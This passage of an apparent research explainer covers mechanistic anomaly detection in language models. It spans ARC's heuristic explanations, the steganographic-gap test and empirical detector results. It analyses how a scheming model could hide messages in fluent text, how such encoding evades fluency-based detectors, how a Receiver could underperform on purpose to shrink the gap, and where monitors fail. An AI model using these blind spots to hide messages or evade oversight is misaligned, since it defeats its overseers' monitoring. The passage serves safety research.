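Many arguments may fit the same behaviour, and the choice between them determines which behaviour counts as normal. For example, a table listing every input in the trusted set and the model's output for it would fit the model's behaviour on that set perfectly. But the table would not cover any other input, so a detector that used it would flag everything new.

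ARC measures the quality of an explanation with surprise accounting, which adds two quantities in bits. The first is how surprising the explanation itself is, meaning how many things in it just happened to work out. The second is how surprising the behaviour remains given the explanation. ARC demonstrates this on a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

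| What the explanation points out | Cost of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could be TRUE or FALSE, so specifying each one takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three-quarters of the time, which reduces this to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits per output. Describing the pattern of NOT gates saves barely more bits than the description takes. Combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates, however, it shows that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other half. The OR of the two halves is therefore always TRUE, which fully explains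 the outputs.

ARC suggested starting with a general form of explanation with adjustable numbers, and letting an optimiser adjust them until the total surprise is as low as possible. It expected to do this alongside the model's training, to account for any backdoor that training introduced. A table of outputs would still be an acceptable explanation where no other explanation has lower total surprise, as with facts that a model has memorised.

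A good explanation would also improve the simpler detectors that look for unusual activations. Eric Neyman of ARC has argued that outlier detection should use the features that causally explain a model's performance, because raw activations give every direction the same weight. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent activation directions and only three affect the behaviour in question. A common detector measures how many standard deviations an input lies from the average in each direction, squares these distances and adds them. For normal inputs, the sum is about 1,000 and typically varies by about 45. An input five standard deviations out in one of the important directions raises the expected sum by only 24, which is within the usual variation. If the detector uses just the three important directions, the normal sum is about 3 and varies by about 2.4, so the same rise of 24 is easy to detect.

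The three directions are hard to find. For a hidden code, they would be the directions through which the message affects the choice of words, and these may not be the directions that explain ordinary good writing.

### Errors that should not be predictable

If an estimator makes systematic errors, a detector based on it could flag one of those errors as a new mechanism. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) propose that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors.

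Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without calculating anything, one would guess 4.5 for each digit and 90 for the total. The first digit turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the second is 4, which lowers it back to 90. After all 20 digits, the estimate reaches the true answer, 78. Before calculating the first digit, one should expect the next estimate to be 90 on average. If one expected it to go up, one should have raised the estimate already.

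Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set taken from Π. The rule, which the paper calls iterated estimation, is:

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

An estimator's prediction of its later estimate, based only on the smaller set, should equal its present estimate. The name comes from the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, which has the same form. A companion rule, error orthogonality, requires that the error in one estimate not be predictable from the estimate of another quantity. Otherwise, adding a multiple of the second estimate could improve the first.

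Both rules are hard to use as tests. An estimator could pass the first by detecting expressions that contain its own output and treating them as a special case. A realistic estimator would also be a complicated program, so working out what it should estimate about itself is unwieldy.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a condition that one can check from outside, which they call accuracy. It takes a known distribution of problems and requires that the estimator's errors average out to zero over that distribution. In the stronger versions, the errors must also be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors:

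E[ (Y − estimate of Y) · X ] = 0 for each predictor X

This condition turned out to require too much computation. For the average product of several correlated, normally distributed quantities, the researchers proved that computing an accurate estimator of a simple linear form is #P-hard. Such problems are at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, and computer scientists do not believe that any fast general method exists. They conjecture that the same holds for all accurate estimators. Approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions about the predictors, but the researchers left the general case open. Averages of products are basic to calculations about neural networks, so this hard case is not unusual.

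ARC's simplified test case for anomaly detection is safe distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy another, the teacher. If people trust the teacher, they want a student that has not picked up harmful behaviour on inputs that training never covered. The behaviour to explain is the agreement between the two models, which is easier to define than "the diamond is safe" or "the text has no hidden message". A case would be abnormal if the student still agreed with the teacher, but for different reasons than in training.

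### From anomaly detection to beating random sampling

In 2022, anomaly detection was central to the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). About a third of its research went into formalising heuristic arguments and another third into using them to detect anomalies. By June 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* listed mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and described it as "mostly on the back burner". Its author, speaking for himself and not for ARC, writes that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He adds that he could not begin to explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC could, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

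ARC now concentrates on understanding why models perform well. It has set itself a measurable goal, which *Competing with sampling* explains through the problem of rare catastrophes. Suppose that a program C reads a model's outputs and marks the catastrophic ones. Developers want to know how often C would mark an output, and to train the model until this almost never happens. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, estimating it by running the model on random inputs takes about 10¹⁸ runs. But if the structure of the system shows that a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a chance of one in a million, developers can estimate the probability of each event with about a million runs and multiply the results.

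The matching sampling principle generalises from this. It is a conjecture that, for any network, a short explanation of its structure exists which lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling in the same amount of time. If the estimator may take as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, its error must satisfy:

average squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

This is the error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. To keep the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, and averages the error over them. In a version meant for practical use, a second program builds the explanation while the network trains, and may take about as long as the training. ARC thinks this program needs access to the training process because someone could scramble a finished network so thoroughly that its structure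 would be impossible to recover.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. ARC's working rule is that the estimator must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles the behaviour already examined. Suppose that a network takes n bits as input and a rough argument suggests an average output of 0. An estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary statistics would put the average near 1. A mechanistic estimator must answer 100/2ⁿ, because it counts those 100 outputs but has no structural reason to revise its estimate of 0 for the other inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and an estimator given that explanation may answer 1. The rule suits anomaly detection because a model might behave well in every test and badly afterwards.

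#### Following a distribution through a network

ARC's most complete result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The problem is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them.

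A short calculation gives the average output of a single unit without any sampling. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(3a + 4b), where a and b are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum 3a + 4b also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The average of ReLU over such a curve is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), which is about 1.99 here.

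Later layers are harder because ReLU's output no longer follows a bell curve and units that share inputs are correlated. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, summarizes each layer with a list of numbers called cumulants and uses them to estimate the next layer's cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The higher-order ones are all zero for an exact bell curve, so they measure how far the true distribution departs from that shape. Tracking more orders makes the estimate more accurate for a wide network but takes more time.

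*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough precision, the best version of this method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial. In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the method needed around 1,000 times less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy. With four hidden layers, it needed 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has optimised the code yet.

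The method does particularly well on rare events. In one test, it used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. That many runs would usually include no examples of an event much rarer than one in 5,695, so sampling couldn't usefully estimate its probability. The method's typical error stayed below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than one in 5,695.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network. They distilled a random teacher 16 units wide into a student 8 units wide by adjusting the student to reduce the estimated difference between the two. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Safe distillation has the same setting, but this experiment could not test whether safe behaviour is preserved, because a random teacher has none. The researchers also did not look for cases where the student agreed with the teacher for the wrong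 reason.

### The distance to a trained language model

The networks in these experiments had random weights, and the method depends on this. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the missing step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights. In a random network, the departures from a bell curve that matter most are the simple, low-order ones. Training can make particular high-order departures important, and there are far too many possible ones to track them all. ARC expects to need advice about which ones to follow, and does not yet have a general way to produce it.

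ARC's most advanced work applying these methods to a trained network involves an MLP with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the last set of weights is trained. *Competing with sampling* describes substantial progress on this case but no full solution. ARC has also produced a heuristic explanation for the small transformer mentioned earlier, whose estimates came much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proven limits did. That transformer is trained, but it is very small and its task is simple. The explanation also roughly follows the researchers' existing proof, so it does not show that a program could find explanations by itself.

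A language model also differs from the random MLPs in that its inputs are texts people write, whose distribution has no known formula. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes learning that distribution from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically, arguing that nature has not been optimised to fool anyone, but says that ARC has spent very little time on the details. Transformers, unlike MLPs, also move information between positions in a text, and ARC lists even random transformers as future work. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team had earlier found that some white-box methods beat naive sampling, and then moved to theoretical work on simpler models.

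Network depth is a further obstacle. To get outside help with it, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve on ARC's algorithms for random MLPs. According to Cipo's *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, the networks have 32 layers of 256 units, and entrants are limited to 2.72 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations. That is enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of such a network. At the end of September 2026, the newest post listed on ARC's website was *A Mike's-Eye View*.

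Even complete success with this programme would not by itself reveal hidden messages. The program C in ARC's plan reads only outputs, so it cannot detect a perfectly secure scheme, and estimating more precisely how often it raises the alarm would not help. A developer would need a C that also used information about how the model produced the text. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the ingredient on ARC's list for deciding whether an output looks good for the right reasons, but it is the one ARC has given lower priority.

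David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote a series of posts about the obstacles to ARC's plans, in which he doubted that any algorithm would be found soon. ARC researchers replied that a formal framework would be useful in itself. The work on random networks, most of which came later, gives that reply some support. ARC says the goal of beating sampling led it to details of cumulant propagation that it had missed since introducing the method in 2022, and anyone can check whether a new algorithm meets that goal. Nobody has yet written down a goal for anomaly detection that an algorithm could be checked against.

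## Would encoding a message count as an abnormal mechanism?

ARC developed mechanistic anomaly detection with tampered cameras in mind, and its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains why ARC thinks tampering should stand out. Normally a model predicts consistent pictures from several cameras because they all film the same real objects. If someone feeds the cameras a convincing fiction, people still see consistent pictures, but for a different reason, because that person designed them to be consistent.

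A model can hide a message in text without changing why the text reads well. In the weather example, "mild", "dull", "cool" and "damp" all read well after "The weather today is" because the model has learned English and how people describe weather. The sentence reads well for the same reason when the model picks "cool" to send the string 10. The message only determines which of the four words appears. A detector built to explain why the text is fluent would correctly find the ordinary reasons sufficient. This argument and the following analysis of possible repairs are deductions from ARC's definition and do not come from a published source.

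### The behaviour to be explained

A network gives each possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose that the ordinary computation gives the four weather words equal scores and leaves every other word with almost no chance. A second computation then adds 5 to the score of "cool":

probability of "cool" = e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) ≈ 0.98

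The probability of "cool" has risen from 25% to 98%, but the total probability of the four suitable words is still practically 100%. ARC's method explains a chosen function f of the model's output. If f is that total, the second computation adds nothing to it, so f has its normal value for its normal reasons. If f is the probability of "cool", the normal reasons account for only 25 of the 98 percentage points.

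A split of this kind may occur in real networks. *steganography via internal activations is already possible* hypothesizes that when a model writes simple conversation while secretly working on equations, its activations divide into a large part for the conversation and a much smaller part for the concealed reasoning. This is only an analogy, because a separate program extracts the concealed content from the activations, so the model doesn't have to convey it through its choice of words.

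ARC's candidates for f look more like fluency than the choice of "cool". In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman uses high reward as the behaviour to be explained. The detector finds features of the activations that explain why the model scores well on trusted inputs, then uses them to predict its reward on a new input. If they predict the high reward, the model passes. But a reward for helpful, well-written answers is the same whichever of four equally good words the model uses, so the features that explain good writing will predict the reward correctly.

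A detector does have something to find when the hidden message helps produce the result. Suppose a model hides its working in an innocent-looking text, reads the text back and correctly solves a hard problem. If f is the correctness of the answer, the message is one of the causes of f. But the detector would have to cover the step where the message is used, and if the message goes to someone else, that step may happen in a system the monitor cannot inspect.

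### What it would cost to explain more

The obvious fix is to explain the model's whole output distribution, so that any computation that shifts a probability must be explained. In principle, an encoding inside the network could not avoid such a detector, because a message of R bits moves the model's probabilities by at least R bits on average from what they would have been without it, as the information-theoretic argument above showed.

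To detect a hidden message, the explanation would have to predict word choices so precisely that it came close to reproducing the model. Suppose it misses the model's true probabilities on ordinary text by about 0.1 bits per token, with the error varying by topic. A message of 0.02 bits per token would be too small to distinguish from that error. Ordinary word choices also have many small causes, such as the register of the question, the avoidance of repetition, or a phrase common in one profession. If each cause is rare enough to leave out of the explanation, ARC's rule flags everything.

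Training is another source of innocent change. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* points out that fine-tuning always shifts a model's output distribution, so a small divergence from the original model reveals little. It also proves that a model can hide large amounts of data while its divergence stays within the normal range for fine-tuning. This is compatible with the lower bound of R bits, because ordinary fine-tuning can easily move the probabilities by more than that. A mechanistic detector could still do better than measuring divergence, but it would have to account for everything else that the fine-tuning changed.

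A narrower fix is to explain only why the model chose one synonym over another, such as "job" over "employment", given what the sentence means. This leaves far less to explain, but somebody has to decide which wordings are equivalent, and a sender can encode a message without using synonyms. Anwar and colleagues distinguish channels in formatting, in wording and in meaning. In one code that uses meaning, a summary of a loan application presents the applicant's education and occupation as strengths to send one signal and as weaknesses to send the other. Comparing synonyms would miss this code, and it would also miss the weather example, because "mild" and "damp" mean different things.

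The model's certainty about its next word is a better choice of f than fluency. It is easier to explain because it is a single number per token and doesn't require anyone to define synonyms, and perfectly secure encoding inside the network raises it on average. The difficulties with innocent certainty and slow messages remain. Whether encoding counts as abnormal therefore depends on which behaviour people choose to explain before the detector runs, and the most natural choices are behaviours that a hidden message doesn't change.

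### Encoding that people ask for

Even after researchers pick a behaviour that responds to encoding, they have to decide which encodings are normal. People ask models for birthday acrostics, cipher puzzles, and files in Base64, which represents any data with 64 common characters. The first birthday acrostic will look like a new mechanism if the trusted set contains no examples of this kind. But if it contains many, fitting words to prescribed letters is a normal mechanism, and a model that spells out a secret in the first letters of its sentences uses the same one.

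ARC's allowance for bad reasons does not settle the question. Suppose acrostics account for 0.5% of the trusted cases in which the model is nearly certain of a word, and ε is again 0.1%. Every plausibly good set of reasons must then include acrostic writing.

Whether the secret acrostic passes as normal then depends on how specific the explanation is. If the explanation is only that the next word has to begin with C, it covers both the birthday poem and the secret acrostic. If it includes where the C came from, the user's request explains the poem but not the secret acrostic. ARC emphasises what makes a behaviour vary, which favours the more specific explanation, because the letters in trusted acrostics vary with the names that users supply. But nobody can yet produce explanations of a language model that would show which kind the method arrives at.

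An alarm about an unfamiliar but legitimate request need not do much harm if someone can investigate it. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* treats deciding whether an anomaly is bad as a separate step, and suggests using interpretability tools for it. That step is unusually hard for hidden messages, because a reviewer who only reads the flagged text faces the same limits as any other text-only monitor.

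### New situations and old motives

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, uses the example of the diamond in the vault to argue that harmless new mechanisms are hard to separate from harmful ones. In the example, nanobots never appear in the trusted set, but a robber later sends a swarm of them to steal the diamond. The AI guarding it builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. It is unclear whether the diamond stayed there for the usual reason. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that anyone can draw a boundary that classes this case as normal and sensor tampering as abnormal.

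By his account, others at ARC agree that a detector based only on examples will probably raise some false alarms in unexpected situations, but they disagree about how strange a situation has to be to cause one. He suspects that a somewhat different type of drill would be enough, while his colleagues expected it to take something more outlandish. He also doubts that the disagreement means much while nobody has an algorithm to argue about. ARC's original proposal suggests that for some uses, including catching a deceptive model, it may be acceptable to flag unfamiliar situations and supervise them more closely. That could be practical for a vault, but if a language model answers a million questions a day and 1% involve something new, someone would have to review 10,000 answers a day.

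Matolcsi also describes an idea for separating tampering from honest novelty, which is to remove half of the AI's actions and check whether the cameras still match. If the AI has faked two camera feeds, one camera may then show the diamond and the other an empty vault. If the AI was honestly defending the diamond, the diamond may be gone, but both cameras will show that it is gone. He doubts that this always works, because a robber may be the one tampering with the cameras. Removing half of an honest defence then leaves only one camera protected, and the AI looks as if it had tampered with them.

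Sensor tampering is fragile because the readings from several sensors have to be consistent with each other. Hidden messages have no obvious counterpart to this fragility, since each word that carries the message only has to be acceptable on its own. Disabling half of the encoding computation might make the model write "mild" instead of "cool". The receiver would get a garbled message, but the text would be as coherent as before.

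His other objection concerns scheming models, which behave well in training only because it serves some aim of their own. He argues that when such a model betrays its owners, it may be acting for its usual reason, since it has always done whatever was most useful for gaining power. A definition of the usual reason narrow enough to exclude the betrayal may also exclude many harmless new behaviors.

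A scheming model that sends a hidden message fits this description. It wrote helpful text yesterday because that served its aim, and today it adds a message to such text for the same reason. ARC's answer is to look at what the behaviour varies with. The choice between "cool" and "mild" varies with context and chance in the trusted texts, but with the hidden message in the others. That difference exists even if the motive never changes, so the objection seems weaker against encoding than against betrayal in general. But ARC's answer requires an explanation that covers individual word choices, which has the drawbacks described above, and trusted texts that contain no hidden messages.

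### Trusted texts that already contain messages

Matolcsi notes that a scheming model may have been taking small, invisible subversive actions throughout its training. This is a serious possibility for hidden encoding, because researchers assembling the trusted set cannot see the hidden messages they are trying to exclude. Keenan and colleagues define an anomalous mechanism as one absent from the trusted set. By that definition, encoding would not count as anomalous if the model had hidden messages in some of the trusted texts.

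ARC's ε allows for some contamination of the trusted set. If 1% of the relevant behaviour in that set comes from encoding, ε has to be at least 1%, but a larger ε means more false alarms about rare, honest behaviour. Choosing ε also requires estimating how common the hidden messages are, which is hard because nobody can see them.

To guard against secrets that reach the model through its prompt, researchers could collect the trusted texts using only prompts that contain nothing secret. That does not help if training has put both the secret and the tendency to encode it into the weights, because the weights are the same for every prompt. Keenan and colleagues assume a defender who receives the finished weights and knows nothing about the training, so that defender could not rule this out.

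Even with a clean trusted set and a well-chosen behaviour, two different mechanisms may be hard to tell apart. ARC illustrates this with a test for prime numbers. To test n, one picks a smaller number a at random and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A prime passes because its only factors are 1 and itself, while 561 passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its three prime factors, all happen to divide 560. Someone who knew only this test could not say which mechanism had made a number pass.

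Mathematicians later found efficient tests that separate the two, and ARC knows of no clear case where such a test is lacking. The post nevertheless puts the chance at only about 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. A sender who knows about the detector has a motive to look for an indistinguishable mechanism, whereas in the camera example one would arise only by chance.

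### Comparing readers instead of mechanisms

Anwar and colleagues test for hidden messages without defining normal text or normal processing. They reason that people hide messages for a purpose, so a message should eventually affect what its recipient does. They compare a Receiver, which may know the code, with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it. An auditor gives both a task with known answers and scores them with and without the text being checked.

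Write X for the task, Y for the right answer and Z for the text. U(Y | X) is the best average score that a reader of a given type can achieve from the task alone, and U(Y | X, Z) is the best it can achieve with the text as well. The usable information in the text is the improvement, and the steganographic gap Δ is the difference between the two readers' improvements:

I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

Δ = I(Receiver) − I(Sentinel)

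Dividing Δ by the Receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap, the fraction of the text's usefulness that only the Receiver can access. For a given task and Sentinel, a text counts as steganographic if the gap is positive.

Suppose the task in the weather example is to name the two-bit message, and all four messages are equally likely. Without the text, each reader is right a quarter of the time. With the word "cool" and the key, the Receiver is always right, an improvement of 0.75. The Sentinel has no key and is still right a quarter of the time, so its improvement is zero. The gap is 0.75 and the normalised gap is 1, although the scheme is perfectly secure.

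The experiments used cruder codes. In one, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a coin through a series of flips while writing code words in their reasoning. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. A third had learned no code. Each model then read the written reasoning and had to name the coin's final state immediately.

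| Receiver's code | Sentinel's code | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four words | None | 0.92 |
| Four words | Sun and Moon only | 0.29 |
| Sun and Moon | None | 0.70 |

When Receiver and Sentinel were the same model, the gap was about zero. The four-word model's own reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points, while the same texts raised the accuracy of the model without a code by only about 4 points. The Sentinel lacks two code words in both of the table's last two rows, yet the gaps are very different, so the number of unknown words does not predict the gap.

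A second experiment comes closer to the case that an explanation of fluency cannot handle. The models summarised loan applications and then decided from the summaries whether to accept them. The applicant's nationality determined the correct decision, which the financial facts alone gave only about 70% of the time. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to use two ordinary words as a code, writing "employment" in summaries for English applicants and "job" for Welsh ones, and to decide from such summaries. The trained Receiver was right every time, while a Sentinel trained on normal summaries was right 73% of the time, which they report as a gap of 0.28 after rounding. They also found gaps for all five other codes they planted, including one that presents the same facts favourably or unfavourably.

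The same summaries show how hard it would be to clean a trusted set by having another model reword the texts. After a light rewording, the Receiver still decided correctly from "employment" and "job" 84% of the time. A heavier rewording cut this to 38% but damaged the content of about a quarter of the summaries the researchers checked. The code based on favourable and unfavourable presentation survived both rewordings, because a faithful rewording keeps the meaning.

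This approach also handles some requested encodings better than an anomaly detector might. In another test, a model learned to signal the loan decision through the tone of its summary. An untrained Sentinel could also read the tone, and both readers decided correctly about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap. Similarly, a Base64 file or a birthday acrostic should produce no gap with a Sentinel that can read it, even if an unusual computation produced it. A private cipher that a user has legitimately agreed on with the model would still produce a gap.

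None of these tests involved a provably secure scheme. The codes were ciphers, code words and habits that the researchers had planted. The argument that perfectly secure schemes can be detected depends on reasoning like the weather calculation, which requires the auditor to run the Receiver with its key. The auditor cannot make that comparison if the recipient is an unknown person or a model on somebody else's computer.

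Even with access to the Receiver, the auditor must be able to intercept the text, replay it to both readers, and observe their decisions in a safe setting. The message has to affect those decisions during the test, so a recipient that stores the information and acts on it a month later will show no gap. The task must also depend on what the message is about. Anwar and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple letter cipher that left numbers readable. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to answer the original questions, because the numbers were enough, but it rose sharply when the task was to spot planted remarks about being in a test.

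However, the size of the message hardly matters. A single bit that decides whether a loan is approved can produce a large gap, even though it would barely change the model's average certainty. The comparison is therefore most sensitive to messages with large consequences, provided the auditor has guessed those consequences.

The Sentinel must also be capable enough to use the summaries it reads. One code used capital or lower-case headings, and the Sentinel's accuracy on those summaries fell to 48%, well below its accuracy on normal ones, because the style was unfamiliar. Accuracy recovered to 65% when the researchers let the Sentinel first rewrite each summary in its own style. A gap can therefore come from a weak Sentinel rather than a hidden message, so Anwar and colleagues recommend checking whether it persists with several capable Sentinels.

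A Receiver with information about the test can shrink the gap by deliberately doing worse. Ignoring the text would look odd, so it has to do about as well as the Sentinel. Anwar and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the Sentinel's identity secret or using several Sentinels at once.

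## How well do working mechanistic anomaly detectors perform?

Nobody can yet produce the explanations that ARC's method requires, so today's working detectors use simpler measurements. Most measure how far a model's activations are from its activations on trusted inputs, while Keenan and colleagues' method, functional attribution, uses small changes to the weights.

### Distance in activation space

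The simplest detector fits a bell curve to the trusted activations at one layer and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. Activations often rise and fall together, so the distance has to take their correlations into account. The Mahalanobis distance does this:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the list of activations for the new input, and μ is the average of these lists over trusted inputs. The covariance matrix Σ shows how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together.

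Suppose a layer has only two activations, a and b. On trusted inputs both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The formula becomes:

D² = (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19

An input with activations (2, 2) has a D² of 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2, so D is about 2.1. For activations (1, −1), D² is 3.8/0.19, or 20, so D is about 4.5. The second input is farther out despite its smaller activations because it breaks the usual pattern in which a and b rise together. About 12% of trusted inputs lie farther out than (2, 2), while only about one in 22,000 lies farther out than (1, −1).

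A real layer has thousands of activations, and Σ has no inverse if there are fewer trusted examples than activations. Researchers solve this by adjusting the matrix slightly or keeping only some directions. A single bell curve also fits badly when normal activations form several clusters. A common alternative, the local outlier factor, compares how densely trusted examples surround the new input with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours.

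### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Researchers can also create an unusual mechanism on demand without using a backdoor. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a fallible rule when it contained Bob. In addition problems, Bob's rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, which gives 12 + 14 = 36. His rule for whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere is to say yes if its longitude is greater than zero, which gives the right answer for Tokyo but the wrong one for Sydney.

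Their detector was trained only on Alice's easy questions, then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. They trained small probes on each layer to predict Alice's answers, and used Mahalanobis distance to look for unusual combinations of probe outputs. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

In a later progress report, EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score on this test just by recognising whether the prompt said "Alice" or "Bob". The group replaced each name with a set of 16. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve, along with twelve Bob-like names. Detection became harder on several tasks.

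In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used the larger sets of names to compare many detectors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B separately on each task. The tasks included arithmetic, facts about cities, science questions, and judging whether a review was positive or whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. They took the trusted examples from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test examples from the hardest.

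Some of the detectors used the activations directly. Others first passed them through a sparse autoencoder or a normalizing flow. A sparse autoencoder represents activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A normalizing flow transforms them into a simple known distribution.

Another group of detectors used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one component's activations were replaced, for example with their averages. This comes closer to measuring a mechanism because it estimates how the activations affect the answer. A variant called probe shift estimates how the same replacements would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer. Johnston and colleagues also tested whether rephrasing the question changed the answer, and they tried a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from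 true statements.

They scored most of these measurements with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor. For the sparse autoencoder, they also counted how many active features had never been active on a trusted example. These detectors worked online, so they evaluated each new example using only the trusted set. Offline detectors could also use the whole batch of unlabeled test examples, which helps when the same anomaly occurs many times.

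#### How much the results varied

The best online detector had an average AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. The best offline detector, which searched for directions in which the test activations varied more than the trusted ones, scored 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. On Mistral, rephrasing scored 0.506, no better than guessing, and the misconception probe scored 0.642.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table compares three online detectors that all use the local outlier factor and combine their scores across layers.

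| Model and task | Activations | Attribution | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Mistral, city populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.978 |
| Mistral, implied or contradicted | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.887 |
| Mistral, sentiment of reviews | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.409 |
| Llama, addition | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.996 |
| Llama, city populations | 0.581 | 0.479 | 0.484 |
| Llama, sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.659 | 0.741 |

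On Mistral, the attribution detector was nearly perfect on the implication task but worse than guessing on the sentiment task. Anyone looking for an unknown anomaly would have to choose a detector without knowing which task the anomaly resembled.

Some of the failures can be explained by the model or the data rather than the detectors. Llama never learned to answer differently for the two sets of names on the hemisphere, science and implication tasks, so its detectors had little to find. In the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set, which makes even normal test examples look unusual. The city population data had a similar shift, although the Mistral detectors still worked on it. Llama's sentiment results are harder to explain this way, because the model learned to answer very differently for the two sets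 of names and the detectors still missed most of the difference.

Using more detectors did not solve the problem. Across tasks and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor when both used activations, and at 0.99 with those from counting unfamiliar autoencoder features. Detectors that use activations therefore seem to make nearly the same distinctions, whatever the scoring rule. Results from attribution were less correlated, at 0.60, but simply combining attribution with activations did not improve performance.

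Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all the models and tasks. They suggest that such methods may be useful where mistakes matter little, but that high-stakes uses probably require better detectors and tests. EleutherAI had earlier reported the same unevenness with image classifiers. A Mahalanobis detector achieved an AUROC of about 0.8 at recognising images altered to fool an ordinary classifier, but did no better than guessing when the classifier had been trained to resist such images.

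#### What an AUROC means for a monitor

A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can still miss most anomalies when false alarms must be rare. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) re-examined probes for detecting secret cooperation between AI agents. Probes with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85 caught only 17% to 23% of cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. Those figures are themselves unreliable because each part of the test had at most 36 examples without collusion, so a 1% rate meant no false alarms.

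A rough calculation gives similar numbers. If normal and anomalous scores both follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 catches about 20% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.95 catches half. If one output in a thousand is anomalous, the better detector would then raise about 20 false alarms for every anomaly it caught. The 2023 average of 0.95 was therefore not yet good enough for a usable alarm, even on the easy version of the test.

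### Changing the weights instead of reading the activations

Sharkey and colleagues argue that mechanistic anomaly detection needs better ways of dividing a network into mechanisms. Tools such as sparse autoencoders identify which features are active, but the mechanisms are in the weights. Functional attribution tests the weights directly, without dividing the network into parts.

Keenan and colleagues reason that two outputs that depend on the same mechanism should get better or worse together when the model's weights change. They measure this with the loss, which is low when the model gives an output a high probability. Their method adapts influence functions, which researchers normally use to find which training examples caused a behaviour. The adapted version checks whether any trusted example can account for the behaviour.

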